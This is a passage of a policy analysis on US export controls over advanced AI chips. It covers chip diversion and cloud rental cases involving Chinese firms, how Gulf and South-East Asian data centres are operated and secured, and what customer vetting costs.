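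An inspector who finds nothing wrong at one site on one day has not accounted for chips elsewhere. A seller that receives a statement like Megaspeed's should ask for the inspector's own findings, including the dates, sites and serial numbers checked. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips, but according to Tom's Hardware, the company did not disclose how many it owned or what BIS had examined.

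A rough power calculation would have helped plan such a count. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips need about 190 megawatts. The Business Times reports that one Malaysian data centre had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed before reassigning it to another cloud company. That would have been enough for about 49,000 chips, so an auditor would have needed records from several other sites before concluding that all the chips were in use.

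Some of the largest entries in Megaspeed's internal records involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both changed an existing agreement to supply computing power, so Apex would have used the machines without buying them. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that the records do not show hardware reaching China, and that Reuters could not tell from them who used the computing power or whether any Chinese company used it remotely.

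Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. If these were 72-chip racks, which sold for roughly $3 million to $4 million, Apex's money may have covered most or all of the hardware's cost. A supplier that traced the money would have found Alibaba behind it and had to ask whether a company headquartered in China was indirectly buying the machines. That was a legal question even before November 2026, because a sale to Apex itself would have needed a licence.

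The Commerce Department blacklisted Apex on the same day as Megaspeed, over concerns that advanced equipment could reach unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes the decision and says it has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

Bloomberg has also traced Blackwell hardware to a Shanghai data-centre project with links to Megaspeed's founder. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), a Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million loan. Reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which says it complies with the law. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the equipment, and it is unclear whether the United States had authorised the shipment.

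Reporters found the rack because its owner had to describe it to a lender. A supplier could copy their search. A server maker that regularly compared its serial numbers with warranty claims and public loan filings might find others.

Investigators have not yet established the facts that determine which check would have changed the outcome. Singapore police are examining whether servers left Malaysia for somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared, and Malaysia's trade ministry is also investigating re-exports. A surprise count of serial numbers at every site would have been the decisive check if chips did leave. If they stayed and Alibaba used them, the decisive evidence was in Apex's contracts and payments, although the rental might still have been lawful.

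### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, posted on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used them in Thailand. Later accounts often report this as a definite claim that Moonshot trained K3 there. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, for example, Chris McGuire says the White House stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

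Kratsios was more cautious, saying only that Moonshot had probably used the servers to train its models, according to both Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) and World Journal's *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片*. Moonshot did not comment at the time. MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless. The White House's evidence is not public.

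The technology news site The Information gave a different account of K3's training. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* reports that, according to The Information's sources, Moonshot combined Nvidia chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none could supply enough Blackwell chips alone. Engineers improved the connections between the data centres so that the chips could work together. Both accounts could be true if one of the providers had machines in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has found signs of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, but such signs cannot establish where the chips were or who owned them.

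Neither the supplier nor the operator of the Thai servers is publicly known, so it is impossible to tell what checks anyone made. The legal position depends heavily on what Kratsios meant by "acquired". If Moonshot bought the servers, directly or through someone else, the seller needed a licence because Moonshot has its headquarters in China. The seller could have found this out by tracing the buyer's ownership. If Moonshot rented them, the operator could probably have served it lawfully in July 2026, even knowing exactly who it was.

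If several providers each supplied part of the cluster, traffic between their data centres would have been a sign that Moonshot was combining the machines.

Moonshot's later search for chips in Europe suggests that some providers knew who their customer was and set their prices accordingly. CNBC's sources said the company had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, mainly to serve its model to users, though none of them reported a completed deal. One source said that Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50 percent more at the start than a non-Chinese customer, Infobae reports. Providers and their lenders wanted protection in case the United States later banned such rentals.

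Nvidia tried to limit this business by telling its data-centre clients to give Chinese companies no more than 49 percent of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Such a limit stops a data centre from working mainly for Chinese customers but does little to restrict the largest sites. A site with 20,000 B200s could still rent 9,800 of them to Moonshot, nearly 30 times the number that would now require a licence.

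### How much computing power China rents

Individual cases reveal little about how common renting is, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, which cites Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the quantities behind the estimate, in millions of H100 equivalents:

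| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| All sources | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Remote share, calculated from these rounded figures | 22 percent | 32 percent |

Remote access would thus account for more than 40 percent of the growth between the two dates. The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and overseas cloud services, all converted to the number of H100s with the same computing power. The smuggled and rented amounts are the hardest to estimate because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies seldom publish their customers' names.

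An error in the estimate for one source changes every other source's share of the total. Smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the institute's estimated total, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That is roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through the end of 2025. Using Epoch's lower figure in the institute's 2026 total would raise the rented share from 22 to 25 percent, and using the higher figure would reduce it to 19 percent.

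Other researchers have reached quite different results. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and put the rented share at more than a third. By November, using a new model, ChinaTalk had lowered its estimate of that share to about a fifth. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent, which would make rented chips over a third of the combined total.

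Researchers also have to guess which data centres serve Chinese customers. ChinaTalk counted capacity at sites whose tenants are "likely" Chinese, and about 94 percent of that capacity was in three data centres in Johor. This method can detect large buildings with one dominant tenant, but it would probably miss a Chinese company renting a few hundred chips at each of several sites, or one renting through a local company like the developer's in Kuala Lumpur.

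The institute's forecast for 2027 needs particular care. The institute was calling for tighter limits on cloud access when it published its figures, so the forecast seems to describe what would have happened without the November 2026 rule. The institute also had a policy to promote, though its estimate for 2026 is close to ChinaTalk's latest one. It is reasonable to conclude that renting supplied between a fifth and a third of China's AI computing power in 2026 and was at least as important as smuggling.

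### Patterns across the cases

The cases differ most in the quality of the evidence and in what someone would have been required to do at the time if the answer had been correct.

| Case | Main evidence | Question that mattered most | Legal effect of a correct answer at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 917 servers | Prosecutors' charges | Where would the machines run? | The seller had to stop if they were going to China |
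| 300 servers in Malaysia | Unnamed people and a company register | Who was behind the local company? | Probably none |
| Megaspeed | Internal contracts, trade records and official statements | Were the chips still there, and who had paid for them? | A licence if chips left for China or Apex was really the buyer |
| Kimi K3 | A White House official's post | Did Moonshot buy the servers or rent them? | A licence if it bought them, probably none if it rented |

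In the two cases with a known tenant, the company that signed the contract was registered in South-East Asia, but its parent was in China. Apex's parent was easy to find because it is Alibaba, a famous company. The Kuala Lumpur company's parent was harder to find because the owners had placed an offshore company between the two. A check of only the place of registration would have missed both Chinese parents.

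Someone in the chain often had the missing information. The Malaysian data centre knew its tenant, the investment fund's manager had signed up the Chinese customers, and Megaspeed had Apex's deposits in its accounts. Their suppliers may not have known this. Better identity checks by the operator would not have helped where the operator already had the information and a financial reason to withhold it. The supplier needed a right to inspect the contracts and payment records, either itself or through an auditor.

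The customer or the contract also changed after the first check. The developer in Malaysia replaced its Singapore subsidiary with a new Malaysian company, a Beijing company took over a lease meant for an American one, and Apex expanded an existing agreement. Customer records that were accurate when the servers shipped would have been out of date within months.

However, the cases do not support a single remedy. Counting serial numbers might have shown whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Malaysia, but it would have found nothing wrong with the 300 rented servers, because they never moved. Tracing the tenant's ownership would have identified the Chinese developer, but in the Singapore case there may never have been a tenant.

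## Who should run and protect facilities abroad

The company that runs a data centre decides who enters the building, who holds the administrator accounts and which tenants may rent the machines. Asking customers better questions doesn't help much if that company is willing to hide the answers. In the Wall Street Journal's account, the operator of a Malaysian data centre knew its tenant was Chinese and asked it to work through a local company. A government that doubts an operator can insist on a different one, and the United States has begun to do something like this in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

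### Three ways to divide control

An American cloud company can run its own site abroad, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does in the UAE. A local company can run the site under conditions that BIS attaches to chip licences, the arrangement for the Saudi company Humain. Or a local company can own the land and buildings while American companies run the machines, which is roughly the plan for a large campus in Abu Dhabi. The table shows the usual division of control, though contracts and licences can change it.

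| | American company operates | Local company operates under licence | Local owner, American operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The American company hires and vets them | The local company does, within any limits in the licence | The owner staffs the building, the operator staffs the machines |
| Encryption keys and administrator accounts | The American company, or customers that keep their own keys | The local company | The American operator |
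| Choice of tenants | The American company | The local company, within any limits in the licence | The American operator, unless the lease gives the owner a veto |
| Guards and doors | The American company | The local company | The owner outside, often the operator inside its own halls |
| What American courts can reach | The company, its executives and its data | Any assets or staff in the United States | The operator, but not necessarily the owner |
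| What the host's courts and police can reach | Everything on the site | Everything on the site, and the company itself | Everything on the site, and the owner |

American law enforcement officers with a warrant can obtain an American company's data wherever it is stored, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). But they need the host government's consent to enter a building in Abu Dhabi, while the host's own police can enter, seize a server or arrest an administrator whoever runs the site. Choosing an American operator therefore gives Washington more information and a stronger threat of punishment, but not physical control.

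When a local company operates the facility, BIS relies mainly on its power to block future chip exports. This threat is strong while the company is still building and plans to keep buying chips for years, but it weakens once the company has all the chips it needs.

### What the site has to protect

Each danger to a data centre is easiest to stop at a different point. Someone stealing chips has to carry them out, so the people who control the loading dock matter most. A hidden user never visits the site, so only the people who manage accounts and contracts are likely to notice them. No operator can stop an air attack, so the building depends on the host country's armed forces for protection.

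Model weights are harder to protect because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A one-terabyte file of weights fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. The last column of the table applies these levels to a site abroad.

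| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources | What a foreign site would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Locked doors, strong passwords, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | A security team, encrypted storage, monitored entry |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Vetted staff, very few people with access to weights, no administrator able to copy them alone |
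| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Weights that stay encrypted in use, tight limits on outgoing data, inspection of hardware before installation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Near-total isolation, with the host government treated as a possible attacker |

Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national-security agencies. A host state also has advantages that a distant attacker would have to work to gain. It can order a telephone company to intercept traffic, send inspectors into the building, or pressure local staff and their families. A site that could resist routine spying by a distant country might therefore be unable to resist spying by its host.

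Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, reduces the damage a guard or a thief with a stolen server can do. It does less to stop an administrator who controls the software or the keys. For protecting model weights, where the keys are kept and who can approve software changes therefore matter more than the guards' nationality.

### The arrangements for G42 and Humain

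The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, would build a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt, and run it with several American companies. The two governments promised to strengthen KYC procedures together and reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] and approved cloud service providers". The announcement did not settle who would vet those companies' customers.

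G42 had already changed its business to reassure Washington. It disposed of Huawei equipment and a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, citing Bloomberg. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 the same year and took a seat on its board. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal. The seat gives an American company some influence over G42's strategy, but a minority director does not normally approve tenants or read access logs.

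In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Both approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor their compliance.

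If each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, 35,000 of them have an aggregate TPP of about 1.9 billion, nearly 160 times the threshold in §744.24. They would fill about 490 racks and use a little over 70 megawatts, less than a tenth of the campus's first gigawatt.

The announcement did not list the security and reporting requirements. G42 presents its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as meeting American export rules, but outsiders can't compare the system with unpublished requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer plan for the region. Other operators would then also know what they had to build.

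Humain and G42 started with the same quantity of chips and the same public conditions, but BIS has since treated them differently. Exporters still need licences to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, so BIS can revise Humain's conditions each time the company wants more, whereas G42 no longer has to wait for a licence.

### The July 2026 rule and its approved list

BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of close export-control partners, on 10 July 2026. By itself, the move would have let anyone in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence, at least as BIS was then enforcing its rules. BIS therefore kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted a short list of recipients, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* explains.

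| Approved recipient | What it can receive | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Advanced chips, and other sensitive goods under License Exception STA | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | The same | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Advanced chips only | 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect |

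License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization) allows trusted recipients to receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. Approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. MGX, an Emirati technology investor, is not on the list of approved recipients, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving it. The November 2026 rule also has an exception for preapproved entities in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight.

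An exporter must check that the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The buyer and any intermediary need not be listed, so an unlisted distributor can buy servers for G42. The copy of the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) leaves the address column blank for both G42 and Core42, so an exporter can use the list to confirm that a company is approved, but not that a particular building belongs to it. BIS's abolished approval programme for data centres required a security file for each site. The July rule sets no security standard for the approved companies' sites and no limit on the number of chips.

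It is unclear whether "end user" includes tenants. If a company that rents G42's machines is an end user of the chips, G42 can serve only tenants on the list; otherwise, it can serve any tenant that other rules allow. BIS's 2009 advice, which treated computing capacity as a service, supports the more permissive reading. So does G42's business, because the company sells computing power to governments and industries across the Middle East and Africa. An exporter should still ask BIS before relying on this reading, since BIS now reads other parts of the EAR as covering remote users.

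Being on the list does not remove the restrictions on end users and end uses in part 744 of the EAR. Since November, those restrictions have included §744.24, which applies to G42's and Microsoft's sites in Abu Dhabi as it does to sites elsewhere abroad.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list through an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. BIS says it will consider an applicant's compliance record for License Exception STA, but it gives no separate criteria for chips. Thirty days is very little time to inspect a large data centre, so an applicant that has already had an independent audit would probably have an advantage.

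### What becoming a "U.S. company" could mean

BIS said in the July rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it did not define that phrase. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know how the companies could comply. EnterpriseAM raises possibilities that would have quite different effects.

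| Possible change | What it would give American authorities | What it would leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Register in a US state | A company that American courts can reach more easily | Owners, managers and staff |
| Sell a majority stake to an American company | American control of the board | The location of the site and the host's power over it |
| Put sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board | American control of chosen systems, keys or tenants | The rest of the group |

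Registration alone would probably not satisfy BIS, because most of its chip rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. A separate board for sensitive operations would be less drastic than a sale, and it could do more for security if it controlled the administrator accounts and could refuse tenants.

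The regulation is also stricter than BIS's explanation of it. Under a note to the list, approval for both companies will "automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for companies that have become American. G42 could therefore complete a sale in March and still lose its approval. Either way, the companies need a written decision from BIS, which might not come in time if they apply after 7 March. A server maker that accepts an order for delivery in May 2027 should make the sale conditional on a renewed approval or a licence.

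American ownership would also hurt G42's business. The company sells governments "sovereign AI", which lets them run AI on its machines while keeping legal and political control over their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that coming under American law would "fatally compromise" that pitch. An American operator appeals to Washington because the US government can obtain data from it, but that power makes the operator less attractive to a ministry in Africa or the Gulf.

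The reason for the clause is also unclear. BIS may want a set date to review whether technology has reached China. The Trump administration may instead want something to bargain with, or an American stake in a valuable company. G42 has told EnterpriseAM only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements. If the aim is security, changing the shareholders will achieve little unless it also changes who manages the accounts and checks the tenants.

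### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked American-run data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The strikes caused fire and structural damage and disrupted power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged equipment.

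AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that if one zone fails the others can keep running. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, and several banks and payment companies lost services. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took that whole region offline.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS acknowledged it could not recover data held only in one of its UAE zones or only in Bahrain. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

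These sites provided general cloud services. AI campuses would be larger targets and far more expensive to replace. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that AI data centres cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost at least $250 billion.

Backups protect a bank better than they protect a training run. A bank can restore its records on ordinary servers in another country within days or weeks, but a developer that has saved its partly trained model elsewhere needs another large cluster to continue training. Each saved copy is also another set of weights that someone could steal. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, so a developer in a war zone has to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of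 losing the model.

Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. These measures would help but would not make a site safe. If defences stop 95 percent of incoming drones, two or three out of fifty would still get through on average. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. An operator can limit the damage by spacing its buildings apart, separating their power supplies and keeping tested backups, but it depends on the host state to shoot down the drones.

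An attack can also hide the loss of chips. Firefighters, repair crews and contractors enter in a hurry, and the operator removes wrecked servers in bulk. A dishonest manager could report working chips as destroyed and sell them. The operator should therefore record the serial number of every damaged machine and have an independent witness present when it disposes of them.

A site may be more likely to be attacked if an American company runs it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain facility because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. The Guards later threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia by name. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames the US government for turning these data centres into dual-use facilities that also serve its military.

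The Guards' statement supports that argument, though a combatant has reasons to describe a civilian target as military. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that the American government keeps classified work inside the United States, but that contractors' data at the damaged sites may have been affected. Local ownership might not have helped much, because Iran was attacking Gulf countries that host American bases, and a campus owned by G42 but full of American tenants would probably have been an attractive target too. Keeping military work out of commercial sites would at least remove one reason to attack them.

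### Whether American operators are easier to hold to account

BIS evidently favours American operators. It exempts American-headquartered recipients from its destination-based licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries, and its July list gave the eight American companies approval with no end date. An American parent has executives, bank accounts and customers within reach of American courts. If it lies to BIS about a data hall in Abu Dhabi, American prosecutors can charge the company and the people responsible without asking another government to arrest anyone.

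The public cases don't show whether American operators also choose their tenants more carefully, but they do show that an American address is weak evidence that a company is reliable. Aivres Systems, identified as the supplier behind Megaspeed's $804 million order, is a Californian company linked to China's blacklisted Inspur group. If registering in Delaware were enough for BIS to treat G42 as American, BIS would be repeating the mistake of judging a company by its address.

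American operators also earn money from large tenants and may be reluctant to investigate them. The threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent if nobody discovers the violation. An American company that never allows outside audits could be a worse choice than a local one that lets inspectors count its chips and read its customer contracts.

### Favouring American companies

The exemptions look protectionist. In Abu Dhabi, eight American companies have permanent approval, while the UAE's leading AI company has approval for only 270 days and has been told to become an American company. EnterpriseAM suggests that one reason for this instruction may be that the US administration wants shares in important companies, like the stake it holds in the chip maker Intel. Local operators in South-East Asia have a similar complaint, since they need licences that their American competitors do not.

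BIS has a reasonable case for treating American and local companies differently if the difference between them is accountability. But a local company can't overcome that difference by running a better data centre, because there is no published standard for it to meet. BIS could judge operators more fairly by publishing its security requirements and applying the same audits to American and local companies. Local companies would still be at some disadvantage, because prosecutors would find them harder to reach.

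A stronger objection is that the exemptions leave American companies' tenants less examined. When a shipment needs no licence, the chips leave before BIS has a chance to ask who will rent them. Monthly reports provide some of that information for Malaysia and the other four countries, but the July rule for the UAE doesn't require similar reports. Under §744.24, a chip seller must still obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, but a server maker may not want to press Amazon or Microsoft, which are among the industry's largest buyers.

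*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics of the July rule feared G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. That fear was reasonable before §744.24 took effect in November. The remaining danger is a tenant that conceals its parent company, and BIS would be more likely to find such a tenant if listed companies had to report their largest tenants.

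### What local operators contribute

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that the United States needs more computing power than it can build at home. The Middle East Institute describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" led by the country with the most computing power, and concludes that America must build with partners abroad. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, told The National that the first export approval reflected confidence between the two governments (*US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025). Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argues that the July rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

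A state-backed local company can obtain land, electricity and permits quickly. G42's chairman, for example, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. The argument about the race with China is less complete, because computing power in Abu Dhabi adds to America's lead only while American companies can use it and Chinese companies can't.

Demand for the campus is still uncertain. Officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take one gigawatt, a fifth of its capacity. By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, said the Gulf had offered abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction, but that the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head".

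Other companies are still expanding in the Gulf. Microsoft has a 200-megawatt data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, and both Microsoft and Amazon said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. They may expect the war to end, or find that stronger defences cost less than starting again somewhere with less electricity.

The local company can supply the building, electricity and perimeter guards without controlling the accounts, while an American operator holds the keys and approves tenants. An independent auditor could then count the chips and review the customer list. A government that insists on sovereign control of its own data will object, and may accept only a separate, locally controlled hall for its ministries. BIS could limit the number of chips in that hall without applying the same limit to the whole campus.

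### Keeping weights away from the host state

A host state still has physical access to a site even when an American company operates it. BIS's January 2025 limits on extracting weights no longer apply, nor does its export control on the weights themselves. The main protections now are the developer's interest in keeping its model secret and any conditions in an operator's licence.

No Gulf government is publicly known to have taken a model's weights from a data centre. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft by a state might never become public and few frontier models have been trained in the region. G42's closeness to the Emirati government is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of theft.

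A developer can avoid much of the risk by choosing what to send abroad. It could train its most capable model at home and serve an older one from Abu Dhabi. Customers in the region could still use the best model from the United States, with little loss of speed. The U.S. Department of Commerce promotes the campus as a way to serve people within 3,200 kilometres. A round trip over that distance takes a signal in optical fibre about 32 milliseconds, compared with 120 milliseconds for a data centre 12,000 kilometres away. The difference of less than a tenth of a second hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to finish an answer, but it may matter more for a voice assistant or a robot.

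The case for putting frontier models in the Gulf therefore depends mostly on electricity and capital. If a developer can't find enough of either at home, it has to decide whether the extra computing power is worth the risk to its weights. It should assume that the host government could become hostile, because friendly relations in 2026 do not bind whoever governs the country later, while the model is still valuable.

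## What vetting costs and how host countries respond

Government estimates of what KYC checks cost mostly cover paperwork. Operators and host countries stand to lose more from late chip deliveries and departing customers, but those losses are much harder to measure.

### What officials have counted

BIS estimates that there would be about a hundred more licence applications a year and that each form would take 29.7 minutes, which comes to about 50 hours a year for all companies combined. Tracing the investors in a single Cayman Islands fund could take more than 50 hours.

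Under the Commerce Department's January 2024 draft rule, a provider's costs would have depended mostly on how many foreign customers it had, even if each one rented very little.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress. In *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, it estimated that the bill would require seven more staff at BIS and cost the government $9 million between 2025 and 2030. For private companies, CBO concluded only that compliance costs and lost revenue would exceed $206 million, the annual level at which a bill counts as a major burden on business, so the true cost could be $250 million or several billion. The calculation also leaves out losses to foreign operators, such as one in Malaysia, because the law behind it counts only costs to people and companies in the United States.

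CBO also wrote that, under the regulations then in force, BIS was not authorised to require licences for remote access. That supports the companies that dispute BIS's claim to have restricted such rentals since 2023.

### Small and large providers

If the Johor company rents out its 1,600 chips for $2 an hour each and customers use them all year, it earns about $28 million. A small compliance team, with outside lawyers and searches of company registers, might cost $600,000, or about 2 percent of that income. A provider with 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion at the same price, and spending ten times as much on vetting would take only 0.3 percent of its income. The prices are assumptions, but small operators will generally spend a larger share of their income on vetting, because even a company with five tenants needs someone who can read a shareholders' agreement.

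Waiting for a licence could cost far more than the checks. If the Johor company's servers arrive six months late, it loses about $14 million in rent while still having to pay for the building. The lost rent alone is more than twenty times the annual cost of its compliance team.

American competitors in Malaysia and the other four countries avoid that wait if they meet the reporting conditions. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a "two-tier operating environment". The American companies also have some continuing costs from reporting. BIS publishes the instructions on its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* and warns that they may change.

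### Investment and Chinese demand in South-East Asia

Most analysts think Malaysia has the most to lose because it has gained the most from the region's building boom, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion, or about US$30 billion, made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

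Malaysia approved those projects before the rule took effect, so the figure shows how much is at stake but does not measure losses. Most commentary since then is forecast, including the brokers' views in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Type |
|---|---|---|
| RM123.5 billion approved, January to September 2026 | Malaysian Investment Development Authority | Official count of plans |
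| RM18.2 billion in construction contracts in 2026 | Department of Statistics Malaysia | Official count of awards |
| 55 of 117 approved data centres operating in November 2026 | Trade ministry | Official count of sites |
| Chip orders largely intact for six to twelve months | RHB Investment Bank | Forecast |
| Demand moving towards American customers | Kenanga Investment Bank | Forecast |
| Slower AI investment into 2027 | CGS International | Forecast |

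The brokers advise investors, and their reassuring forecasts are mainly about construction companies. Kenanga expects little harm to the builders it follows because their clients are mostly Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. A locally owned operator can infer very little from that about its own chances of getting chips. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor who earns his living from the market there, told The Straits Times that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective".

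It will be hard to tell which cancellations the rule caused, because Malaysia had approved far more data-centre capacity than it expected to use. The 117 approved projects could draw up to 23,500 megawatts. According to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, the energy ministry expects the whole country to need 22,500 megawatts in 2027, with data centres using 11 percent of that, or about 2,500 megawatts. Even the ministry's forecast for 2050 implies only about 10,500 megawatts for data centres. Many of the approved projects would probably have stayed small or never opened regardless of US policy.

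The value of Chinese demand is also uncertain. At $1.50 an hour each, the million H100 equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 would rent for roughly $13 billion a year. The hourly price is a guess, and newer chips usually cost less for the same amount of computing. Malaysia would not lose the full sum, since some of the chips are in other countries and operators spend much of their income on imported hardware. BIS may also license some of the rentals. Nvidia's 49 percent limit on Chinese customers might have reduced demand anyway. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the limit covered new business at Nvidia's cloud partners.

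American investment could replace part of the loss. Google plans to spend US$15 billion in Malaysia over two years, and its own sites there do not need destination-based licences for chips. Local landlords could lease data halls to such companies, but local cloud providers would have to compete with them.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have run KYC checks on a large scale for decades, with poor measured results. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (*Policy Design and Practice*, 2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. He found that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the criminal money authorities recovered.

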